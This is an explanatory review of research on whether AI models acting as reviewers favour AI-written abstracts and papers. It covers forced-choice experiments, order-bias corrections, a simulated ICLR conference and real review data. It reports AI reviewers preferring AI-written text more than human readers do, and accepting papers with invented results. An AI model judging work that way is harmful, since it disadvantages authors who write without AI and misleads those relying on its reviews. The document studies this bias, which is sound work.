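# Preference for AI-written abstracts among AI reviewers and human readers

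## AI reviewers, AI-written abstracts and how a preference is measured

Researchers increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write or polish their abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. Some also use the models as AI reviewers, asking them to score, rank or recommend other people's papers or abstracts. When an AI reviewer has to choose between a human-written and an AI-written abstract of the same paper, it usually picks the AI-written one. That could be a fault peculiar to models, a taste that people share, or recognition of better writing.

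Models choose AI-written abstracts more often than people do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models preferred abstracts by OpenAI's GPT-4 78% of the time, while human readers preferred them 61% of the time. The human preference varies between studies, and researchers have not established how much of either preference comes from quality, perceived readability or something else in the style.

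AI reviewing is already in use. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, at less than $1 a paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so we cannot tell from the pilot whether the system favoured AI-written papers. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Informal use is probably wider. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing.

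### What an abstract is for

*Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, asks authors to state the study's background, purpose, basic procedures, main findings and principal conclusions in the abstract, and not to overinterpret the findings. It says abstracts need care because they are the only substantive part of an article that many databases index, and the only part that many readers read. Because the information in abstracts often differs from that in the text, as the guidance also warns, a good abstract is imperfect evidence of a good paper.

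For *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*, Shiely, Gallagher and Millar (2024) surveyed researchers about the order in which they read a paper. Of the 139 who answered in full, nearly all Europeans, 98.6% read the abstract first, and 28% of the abstract-first readers stopped there because the paper was not relevant to them. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, lists paywalls, slow internet connections and articles in a foreign language among the reasons why the abstract may be all that a reader can get.

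In a literature search, choosing between abstracts is in effect choosing between papers, and Laurito and colleagues built their experiment around this situation. They asked the model which of two papers would be more appropriate for a literature review and allowed it to include exactly one. The prompt appears in an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024). Both abstracts described the same paper, so the underlying research gave no reason to prefer either. *AI-AI Bias* concedes that style is a more relevant cue for papers than for consumer products, since the prose of an abstract is a sample of the prose of the paper.

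### AI-written and AI-edited abstracts

An AI-written abstract is composed by a model from the paper or extracts of it, while an AI-edited abstract is a human's abstract that a model has reworded. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, made both kinds from the same 150 machine-learning papers, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model wrote the first kind from the full paper and produced the second by rewriting the authors' abstract, with the paper's title also provided. The guidelines for both were the same, with a length of 150 to 200 words and short, direct sentences.

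A model that edits an abstract starts from the authors' choice of which result to lead with and which caveat to keep, whereas a model that writes from the full paper makes that choice itself and can make it badly. Findings about one kind of abstract may therefore not apply to the other, and readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study rated the two differently.

Recent abstracts labeled as human may have been written or edited with a chatbot, which could distort the comparison. Akpinar and colleagues used only papers from October 2019 to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and Laurito and colleagues took theirs from a collection published in 2019. Differences in length could also distort the comparison. Without a word limit, the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones, so the researchers told the models to match the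 human length, which they roughly did.

### AI–AI bias and self-preference

AI–AI bias is a model's tendency to favour text by any language model more than its quality warrants. Self-preference is the narrower tendency to favour text that the same model wrote. If all models favour the same kind of text, an author can use one AI-written abstract for any AI reviewer, but if each favours its own, the author has to guess which model will review the paper.

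How much preference a text's quality warrants cannot be measured directly. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), answering critics in *Reply to Yu et al*, therefore define AI–AI bias as the extent to which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. For the GPT-4 abstracts, the difference is 17 percentage points. This definition makes human readers the standard, so it understates the bias if fluent prose misleads people too, and overstates it if models notice real merits that people miss. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shows misalignment only to the extent that one treats their research assistants' opinions as the ground truth.

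Self-preference calls for a different comparison. Laurito and colleagues used the same five models to write texts and to choose between them, which produces a grid of 25 results for each type of text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, split each result into parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ*s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*y*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human one, and μ is the overall level. *a*ᵢ is the appeal of model *i*'s text to all choosers, and *b*ⱼ is model *j*'s general preference for AI text. *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 when a model is judging its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text. *e*ᵢⱼ is noise.

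For abstracts, γ was −0.010. Models chose their own text 60.5% of the time and other models' text 61.5% of the time, so the cause of their preference for AI-written abstracts was common to all five. The test could easily have missed an own-text premium of less than about five percentage points. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the result is relevant to that business, but the underlying counts are public and anyone can redo the calculation. The result covers only the five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B), which date from 2023 and 2024.

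### Forced choice and scoring

In a forced choice, the evaluator sees two texts and must pick one. The preference rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator picks the AI-written text, with 50% meaning no preference.

The measured preference for AI-written abstracts depends on how undecided answers are counted. Laurito and colleagues discarded replies in which a model made no clear choice, but they let human readers answer that they had no preference. In the 2024 preprint, readers chose the GPT-4 abstract 167 times, the human one 88 times and neither 24 times. The reported 60% rate at which readers preferred the GPT-4 abstract is based on all 279 answers. Dropping the undecided answers, as the researchers did for the models, raises it to 65%, somewhat closer to the models' rate.

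These comparisons were blind, so nobody told the evaluator who or what had written each text. A blind evaluator may still suspect a particular source, and that may affect the verdict. To study this, Akpinar and colleagues divided their 69 readers into a group that saw the true source of each abstract and a group that had to guess how much a model had contributed.

Instead of forcing a choice, researchers can score one text at a time and compare the averages. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had AI reviewers rate whole papers from 1 to 10 in a simulated conference, where an average of 6 meant acceptance. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used a coarser scale in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. Human reviewers who did not know the source of the abstracts voted to accept or reject them after other participants had edited them. Some studies use both methods. Akpinar and colleagues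 collected ratings of trust, clarity and other qualities, and also asked readers to name their favourite of three versions.

The same preference can look small in average scores and large in head-to-head comparisons. Li and colleagues found that, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, AI-written papers averaged 5.77 and human-written papers 5.44. In matched pairs, the AI-written paper won 47% of the time and the human-written paper 19%, and the remaining pairs had no winner.

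Scores can also hide a preference, because models tend to give different papers similar scores. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Two models that read the text of the same manuscripts, without the figures, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. If a model gives good and bad papers nearly the same score, its scores are unlikely to reflect a modest difference between two abstracts of one paper.

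Forced choice has roughly the opposite weakness, because it can produce a winner where the evaluator sees almost no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on the same pairs of answers, using both scoring and forced choice. The average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models still picked winners when forced to choose, and often picked a different one when asked again. Irrelevant features also affect forced choices more than scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether superficial features that a model judge favors could change its verdict. Forced choices flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for scores.

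*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues for forced choice. It estimates the highest reliability a single model judge can reach in telling AI systems apart, however many test items it sees, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This ceiling was 0.986 for choices and between 0.60 and 0.80 for scores. The result conflicts less with Tripathi and colleagues than it first appears, because reliability means giving the same answer again, and a model that picked the AI-written abstract every time would be perfectly reliable. Forced choice is probably more sensitive for detecting a preference, but it cannot establish whether the preference is deserved.

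### Why each pair appears in both orders

The high reliability of forced choice also depends on balancing the order of presentation. Many models have an order bias, which means they tend to pick the text in a particular position regardless of its content. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, an evaluation that ignores this bias has an error 1.23 times as large as the median effect being measured. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when the experimenters swapped the two texts, the verdict failed to reverse 25% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B, all small models.

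The standard remedy is to show every pair twice, once in each order. A model that always picks the first text then chooses the AI-written abstract once and the human one once, and scores exactly 50%. Order bias can no longer create a preference for AI text, but it can still conceal one. Suppose that position settles a share *p* of the comparisons and that the model picks the AI-written text at a rate *c* in the remainder. The observed preference rate is

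*r* = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*c*

Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the AI text in 90% of the other cases. If the AI text comes first half the time, the model's observed rate of choosing it is 0.40 + 0.18, or 58%.

Their own models were less extreme on abstracts, choosing the first one between 40% and 58% of the time. Those averages can still hide position bias, because a habit of picking the first text on some pairs cancels out a habit of picking the second on others. Żatuchin reanalyzed the 27 runs on products, papers and films that recorded position, and found that order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items. If order decided 40% of pairs, an observed preference rate of 60% would correspond to 67% among the pairs that the model decided on content.

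The higher, corrected rate may exaggerate the bias if it is applied to all pairs, although Laurito and colleagues suggest that it is the true preference when they write that the true bias in their example could be as high as 90%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on pairs of texts and found order bias mostly where the two texts were close in quality. A model may choose by position when it has little preference either way, in which case the corrected rate describes only the pairs on which the model had a clearer preference.

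## How often models choose the AI-written abstract

Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers the same application with different signals of the applicant's identity. They kept each item the same and changed only whether a human or a model had described it. The study, published in July 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers 109 consumer products, 250 films and 100 scientific papers.

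### The experiment on abstracts

The researchers drew the 100 papers at random from a corpus for work on summarising scientific articles. They removed each paper's abstract, gave the rest of the text to a model and asked for a new abstract of roughly the original length. The same five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen) wrote the new abstracts and then chose between them and the human ones. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the study's public files and found that every run contained 93 papers, not 100. The choosing model saw each pair of abstracts in both orders, so each combination of writing model and choosing model normally has 186 comparisons.

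Each comparison took two queries. In the first, the choosing model was given both abstracts, labeled with temporary numbers, and answered in free text. The second query contained only that answer and a request for the number of the chosen abstract. Answers without a clear choice counted as invalid. When GPT-4 had written the AI abstracts, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen gave at most two invalid answers each in 186 comparisons, while GPT-4 gave 11 and GPT-3.5 gave 23.

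In the literature-review prompt, as worded in the 2024 preprint, the researchers told the model to go by the content of the abstracts. The experiment therefore tests whether the writing changes a model's judgement of the work, which is also the worry about AI reviewers. It does not show which abstracts the models considered better written. The researchers used only one selection prompt for papers, so we do not know how much the preference rate depends on the prompt's wording.

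### Results

The table gives the share of comparisons in which models and people chose the AI-written text. People judged only texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| AI-written text | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
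| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Models and people disagreed by far the most about products, where models usually chose the AI-written description and people usually chose the human one. They were much closer on films, and agreed almost exactly on GPT-3.5's summaries. Abstracts fell in between. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, but less strongly than the models did.

The 78% rate applies only to GPT-4's abstracts. The averages in Żatuchin's reanalysis imply that the choosing models picked the AI-written abstract about 61% of the time across all five writing models. If the published 78% and 60% are simple averages over the five choosing models, the abstracts by Llama, Mixtral and Qwen were chosen in only about 56% of their comparisons. The experiment found a strong preference for GPT-4's abstracts and a fairly weak one for the other models' abstracts. Some of the individual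 combinations were not statistically significant, although the combined result for papers was (P = 0.001).

This spread doesn't fit well with the idea that models prefer abstracts simply because an AI wrote them. If they did, abstracts by all five models should have gained about equally. The choosing models seem instead to have responded to something that GPT-4's abstracts had more of, which could be quality or a feature of style.

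Laurito and colleagues warn that if models screen submissions and favour AI-assisted writing, authors will face a "gate tax", meaning they will have to pay for access to the best models or accept a disadvantage. In their data, an author who used GPT-3.5 would have gained much less than one who used GPT-4.

The 2024 preprint reports an earlier round with eight choosing models, including several small ones.

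| Choosing model | Chose GPT-4's abstract | Chose GPT-3.5's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 82% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 79% | 64% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52% | 50% |

All eight models chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than GPT-3.5's. Within a family, larger models also preferred GPT-4's abstracts more strongly. In the Qwen family, the share of GPT-4 abstracts chosen rose with model size, from 52% to 71% to 79%. The smallest Qwen model may have been too weak to tell the abstracts apart. The pattern is equally consistent with a bias that grows with capability and with larger models being better at noticing a good abstract.

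In the final grid of five writers and five choosers, only one of the five sets of abstracts was chosen most often by the model that wrote it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not favour each other's abstracts either, though Żatuchin notes that one pair is not enough to test whether models prefer abstracts written by others from the same company.

The abstract results were fairly stable when the researchers repeated a run. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's abstracts 69% of the time in the January 2024 run used for the published figure, and 71% in a rerun a year later. The film results varied more. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the published one, while its invalid answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. When a model declines to choose that often, dropping its invalid answers can change the result considerably.

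### How much order bias could hide

Order bias can still pull the observed rate towards 50% when every pair appears in both orders. In the example from Laurito and colleagues, position settles 80% of comparisons and the observed rate is 58%. Solving the earlier formula for *c*, the rate at which the model picks the AI text in the remaining comparisons, recovers the hidden preference:

*c* = (*r* − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*) = (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.90

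None of the five models behaved like this with abstracts. They chose the first text between 40% (Qwen) and 58% (Llama) of the time. The model in the example would choose it 90% of the time, because it would also happen to choose the first text in half of the remaining comparisons.

If each model's habit ran in only one direction, these rates would mean that position settled at most a fifth of any model's comparisons. Żatuchin measured the effect more directly, by checking whether a model stayed with the same text when the order changed. For GPT-4's abstracts, the four other choosing models let position decide about 26% of pairs on average. With *p* = 0.26, the observed 78% becomes

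*c* = (0.78 − 0.13) / 0.74 ≈ 0.88

so the models chose GPT-4's abstract in roughly 88% of the pairs that they decided on content. There is a ceiling on this kind of correction. Since *c* cannot exceed 100%, an observed rate of 78% means that position settled at most 44% of comparisons.

Comparisons between models and people should use the 78%, not the 88%, because the human rate has no matching correction. Human readers may also have favoured one position or sometimes stopped paying attention. Giving each reader a randomised set of pairs should balance the effect of order, but either problem would still dilute the measured preference. Some of the 26% may be inconsistency rather than position bias, because a model that answers at random will pick the same position twice in about half of all pairs.

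### The human baseline

Thirteen research assistants supplied the human choices, six for each type of text. Laurito and colleagues recruited them through an online job board, seeking people with diverse backgrounds. They describe the exercise as preliminary, with a small sample, and say its findings are not definitive. Still, how we interpret the abstract results depends heavily on these few readers, because the researchers define bias by comparison with their choices.

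Undecided answers also count differently in the human and model rates. In the preprint, leaving them out raises the human rate for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, readers chose the AI text 114 times, the human text 100 times and neither 35 times, so leaving out the undecided answers raises the rate from 46% to 53%.

The journal's rates of 61% and 49% match neither set, so the underlying answers probably changed between the two versions. The published human rates most likely still count "no preference" answers in the denominator, because they are closer to the rates that include those answers. The product results also support this. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the journal reports 29%, the same as the preprint, which included undecided answers. Without them, the rate would have been 34%.

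If so, the neutral point for them is about 46%, not 50%, because 24 of the 279 answers were undecided and readers with no preference would choose the AI text in half of the rest. The 49% for GPT-3.5's abstracts could then be a slight preference for AI writing rather than for human writing.

The comparison is fairer if undecided answers are treated the same way for both groups. When they are left out, models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and people 65%, a gap of 13 percentage points. If the models' invalid answers are counted as undecided, their rate falls to about 75%, which is 14 or 15 points above the human rate with undecided answers included. Both methods shrink the published gap of 17 points slightly. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, leaving out undecided answers reduces the gap from 11 points to about 7.

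Sampling error is a bigger problem. The preprint's 279 human answers are not independent, because they all came from a handful of people with individual tastes. If they were independent, the 95% interval around the human rate of 60% would run from about 54% to 66%. If readers' underlying preference rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (a guess, but not an extreme one), the interval with six readers widens to roughly 50% to 70%. The models' rate for GPT-4's abstracts still lies outside this wider interval. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the gap between people and models is about the size of the uncertainty or smaller, so it is weak evidence that they differ.

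### From a gap to a bias

Laurito and colleagues accept that good writing might carry real information about the thing described. They reason that any legitimate effect of the prose should influence people too, so quality could explain the models' preference if people chose the AI text just as often. They therefore treat the human preference rate as an upper limit on what quality can explain.

In a preprint a year earlier, the same team interpreted the abstract results more cautiously. They concluded that there was discrimination in the product experiment, but called the result for papers inconclusive because people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts and models might simply write better ones. In the journal version, they describe the human preference for AI-written abstracts as weak and somewhat unexpected, and note that the models' preference was stronger. They conclude that the experiments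 and the human test together provide strong evidence of bias.

This change comes mainly from the test that the researchers applied. In the preprint, they left the question open if people showed a preference in the same direction, whereas in the journal version they count any excess over the human rate towards bias. The numbers for abstracts do not explain the change, because the gap already existed in the preprint: the eight choosing models picked GPT-4's abstracts 73% of the time on average, and people did so 60% of the time.

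The newer test requires more precise human data. For product descriptions, only 29% to 36% of people choose the AI text, so a small sample can show which text people prefer, and that is enough to show that they disagree with the models. People also like the AI-written abstract, so showing that models overvalue it requires knowing how much people like it, and six readers are too few to measure that very precisely.

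People may also share the models' taste but apply it less consistently. If readers chose GPT-4's abstracts at the models' rate of 78% when they read carefully, and picked at random otherwise, they would reach the observed 65% by picking at random in 46% of comparisons. That is a lot of guessing, particularly for readers who could answer that they had no preference. But if six people split the preprint's 528 abstract comparisons equally, each judged 88 pairs of technical texts, so some guessing seems likely and may explain part of the gap. Guessing cannot explain the product results, because random choices can move a rate towards 50% but not past it.

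Models and people may also have answered slightly different questions. Laurito and colleagues say that readers chose the item they preferred, while models chose the paper that was more appropriate for a literature review. A reader might prefer a plainly written abstract but recommend the paper with the more detailed one, or the reverse. It is hard to say whether this difference would raise or lower the human rate, but giving both groups the same instructions would remove the doubt.

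The two abstracts could also differ in content, although the researchers describe their paired texts as equivalent. For products, they tried to ensure this by having GPT-4 reduce the human description to a list of features, which the writing models then worked from. For papers, the writing model had the entire text apart from the abstract, so it could include a method or a result that the human-written abstract left out. A model choosing a paper for a literature review might reasonably prefer the more informative abstract. The writing model could also have introduced mistakes, which neither the choosing models nor the readers would easily catch from the abstracts alone.

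Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the experiment assumes human and AI texts are equal in substance, when human writing, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Some of the apparent bias could then reflect real differences in quality. In a published reply, Kulveit and colleagues said that researchers put substantial effort into their abstracts and that professionals often write product descriptions. This addresses the concern about amateurs, but a careful expert can still write a worse abstract than GPT-4, and many scientists are not especially good writers.

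Yu also suggested that models trained to imitate effective communication may prefer AI text because it communicates efficiently, in which case "prejudice" is the wrong word. Kulveit and colleagues reply that "effective" loses its meaning unless we say for whom. If AI-written text is more effective only with AI readers, people who write without AI are still at a disadvantage, which is the risk the study set out to investigate. This is a good argument for products, where people disliked the text that models favoured, but it is weaker for abstracts, where human readers also tended to prefer GPT-4's.

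The two sides disagree less than it first appears about whether the models respond to authorship or to style. Yu thinks the models may be reacting to surface regularities in the prose. Kulveit and colleagues accept this as an alternative description and compare the result to a halo effect, in which a pleasing style makes the model rate whatever the text describes more highly. They consider that a fault too, because style is poor evidence of the quality of what is being described.

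The models might instead be penalizing the human-written texts. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human prose sometimes carries traces of the writer's nationality, class or gender, and that models may respond to those traces with social prejudices. AI-written prose would benefit from lacking them. For abstracts, this could put authors who write in a second language at a disadvantage. Their data cannot distinguish a penalty on human prose from a preference for AI prose, and they recommend further research.

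The abstracts provide good evidence that models prefer GPT-4's writing and moderate evidence that they prefer it more than people do. Calling the difference a bias also assumes that the six human readers noticed everything of value in the text. The preprint's verdict of "inconclusive" fits these data better than the journal version's stronger conclusion, which is based mostly on the product results.

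### Newer models

All five models date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. No one appears to have published a repeat of the abstract experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Żatuchin's October 2026 analysis uses the models' choices from the original experiment.

A repeat could come out either way. Newer models write better, which could make both people and models prefer their abstracts more often, narrowing the gap between the two groups. Newer models may also be better at judging what an abstract says about the research and less easily swayed by its style. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 gave higher scores to AI-written papers, which suggests that some preference for AI writing remains. But those were whole papers, which differed from the human-written ones in much more than the wording of an abstract.

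Xu, Li and Jiang studied a related question in hiring, where applicants polish their résumés with a language model and employers screen them with a similar one. Żatuchin lists their work among studies in which self-preference varied across models and was strongest in a few of the most advanced ones. The abstract experiment showed no detectable self-preference. The difference could come from the newer models, the type of document or how each study measured preference.

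In a new study of abstracts, adding models would help more than adding comparisons. Żatuchin calculates that a grid of five models with 200 comparisons per combination has a 66% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text. Raising the number of comparisons to 3,000 increases the chance to 85%, while expanding the grid to eight models and keeping 200 comparisons per combination increases it to 86%. This calculation covers only self-preference. Measuring AI–AI bias as the original researchers define it would above all require many more human readers.

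## How AI reviewers score AI-written and AI-edited papers

An AI reviewer at a conference usually scores one paper at a time and reads much more than the abstract. A preference for AI-written abstracts matters more to authors if it carries over to these scores. In a simulated conference, AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. Real reviews written with AI help show little of the same preference once researchers control for paper quality. Experiments that reword a paper while keeping its content explain part of the difference between these results.

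### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues sampled 100 human-written papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 used each paper's keywords to propose a research idea, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a full paper about it in ICLR's format. Each human paper therefore had an AI-written counterpart on the same subject, though the two described different research.

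DeepSeek-R1 also played all the reviewers. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper, read a simulated reply from the authors and scored the paper again. A simulated area chair, who summed up the reviews, added a seventh score, and papers that averaged at least 6 were accepted. The team tested the process on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. The simulated decision matched the real one 73.7% of the time, so the scores carried some information about quality, although this test left out borderline papers.

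The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. In pairs of papers with the same keywords, the AI-written paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, with 8% tied. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points because so many papers scored close to 6.

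Other AI reviewers showed the same pattern. On three of the ten topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the AI-written papers 0.18 points higher and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored them 0.35 points higher. DeepSeek-R1's gap on these topics was 0.26 points.

To find out whether the AI-written papers were better, the team asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, to compare 15 of the pairs without being told which paper was which. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that people preferred the human papers, but good evidence that they did not share the AI reviewer's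 preference on these pairs.

Li, Gu and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, 6.5 to 5.68 on average, so the result is hard to extend to the other pairs. A noisy reviewer is most likely to have made a mistake where the lead is largest, so people might have disagreed with it less often elsewhere. But if the scores reflect quality at all, these were also the pairs in which the AI-written paper was most likely to be better, and people still chose it less often. The researchers had also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin, which probably made people less likely to choose them.

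A more serious limit is that the AI-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. Running them would have taken too long, so the researchers had the model predict the results. The papers are therefore worthless as evidence, and an AI reviewer that accepted 78% of them made a serious mistake. But the invented results, rather than the style, could explain the high scores, because a model can make up clean, favourable results while a human author has to report what happened. The experiment shows that AI reviewers can overrate AI-written papers, but not that the writing is the cause.

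By contrast, *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes an open-access platform for papers by human and AI scientists, reports that AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human-written ones, both among the papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected. The paper takes this as a sign that AI reviewers do not systematically favour AI writing. That doesn't quite follow, because a reviewer can favour AI writing and still score a poor AI-written paper below a good human-written one.

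### Style in the simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to style. The AI-written papers were shorter than the human papers (about 4,600 words against 5,500), with shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary (43% distinct words against 26%). Some features of style correlated with higher scores across all 200 papers. However, because the AI-written papers scored higher, almost any trait that set them apart would show such a correlation.

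Their editing test is more informative because it compares human papers with edited versions of the same papers. The researchers had a model rephrase each paper paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had edited 40% of the text. This 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between the human and AI-written papers.

However, the edited papers had started below the average for all human papers. If the team picked them for their low scores, some would have scored higher the second time even without editing. But the researchers report that scores kept rising with the share of text edited. Selection for low scores cannot easily explain that, so the editing probably had some effect of its own. It may have made the papers clearer, in which case part of the gain was deserved. The researchers did not ask human readers to compare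 the edited papers with the originals.

Rejected papers could also return in later rounds, after DeepSeek-V3 revised them in response to the AI reviews. All the AI-written papers were accepted after at most two revisions, but 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five. Low-scoring human papers tended to deal with bias, risk, attacks or limitations. Real ICLR reviewers had given the persistently rejected papers middling scores of about 5, and the conference had accepted one of them.

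Scores fell as the number of negative words in the abstract rose for human papers, but increased for AI-written papers, whose abstracts stayed positive in tone. Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers penalise papers that frame a critical subject negatively. The evidence is thin because it rests on keyword counts and very few papers that were not accepted, but later experiments on cautious wording point in a similar direction.

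### Reviews of real papers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 real paper–review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR (2024 and 2025), NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had produced, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By that standard, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

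The method cannot tell an AI-written paper from an AI-edited one. An AI-assisted review also differs from an AI reviewer's, because a person submitted it and was responsible for the score. The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

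Scores were higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews for both groups of papers, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for the AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area didn't change this difference. Human reviewers also scored the AI-assisted papers much lower than the others, which suggests that these papers were weaker on average. A difference in quality can produce the same pattern without any favouritism, as the table below shows with invented numbers.

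| Papers (invented data) | Number | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, human-written | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Weak, AI-assisted | 80 | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Strong, human-written | 80 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Strong, AI-assisted | 20 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| **All human-written** | 100 | 6.4 | 6.6 | +0.2 |
| **All AI-assisted** | 100 | 4.6 | 5.4 | +0.8 |

In this example, AI-assisted reviews add one point to every weak paper and nothing to any strong paper, whether or not the paper was written with AI. On average, they still raise the scores of AI-assisted papers by 0.6 points more than those of other papers, because most AI-assisted papers are weak. This is called confounding. Paper quality is related to both AI use and the size of the score increase, so it creates a link between them. The link disappears when we compare only papers of the same quality.

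Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality in several ways, including by comparing human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper, which was possible for 10,945 papers. In that comparison, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers in AI-assisted reviews fell from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.058). Among accepted papers alone, it was 0.13 points, also not significant.

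The researchers also set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. For the weakest papers, scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in the remaining human reviews, but for strong papers they were about the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. The researchers conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers benefit more because a larger share of them are weak.

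The real imbalance is milder than the one in the invented table. The researchers' counts imply that 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into the weakest group, compared with 28% of the other papers. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to papers in that group and nothing to the rest, the imbalance creates an apparent favouritism of

(0.52 − 0.28) × 0.45 ≈ 0.11 points.

This is enough to explain the 0.10-point difference that remained when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, but not the original 0.38. Most of the original gap probably came from other differences between papers with and without AI-assisted reviews. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes those differences too.

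These results don't rule out some favouritism. Among papers of middling quality, one of the researchers' analyses still found that AI-assisted reviews were about half a point more lenient towards AI-assisted papers, a statistically significant difference. The comparison of reviews of the same paper found no significant effect in this group, but it included only about 130 AI-assisted papers. For accepted papers, the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the original 0.38. Accepted papers are also an imperfect control, because the reviews being studied helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

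The detection method relies on samples of text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it probably counted some papers edited with other models as human-written. Such mistakes usually make a real difference between two groups harder to see.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews on its own. In a sample from all ICLR 2025 submissions, GPT-4o's scores exceeded those of human reviewers by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points for other papers. The difference between these two gaps was close to zero in a sample of accepted papers, so the first result may not reflect strong favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

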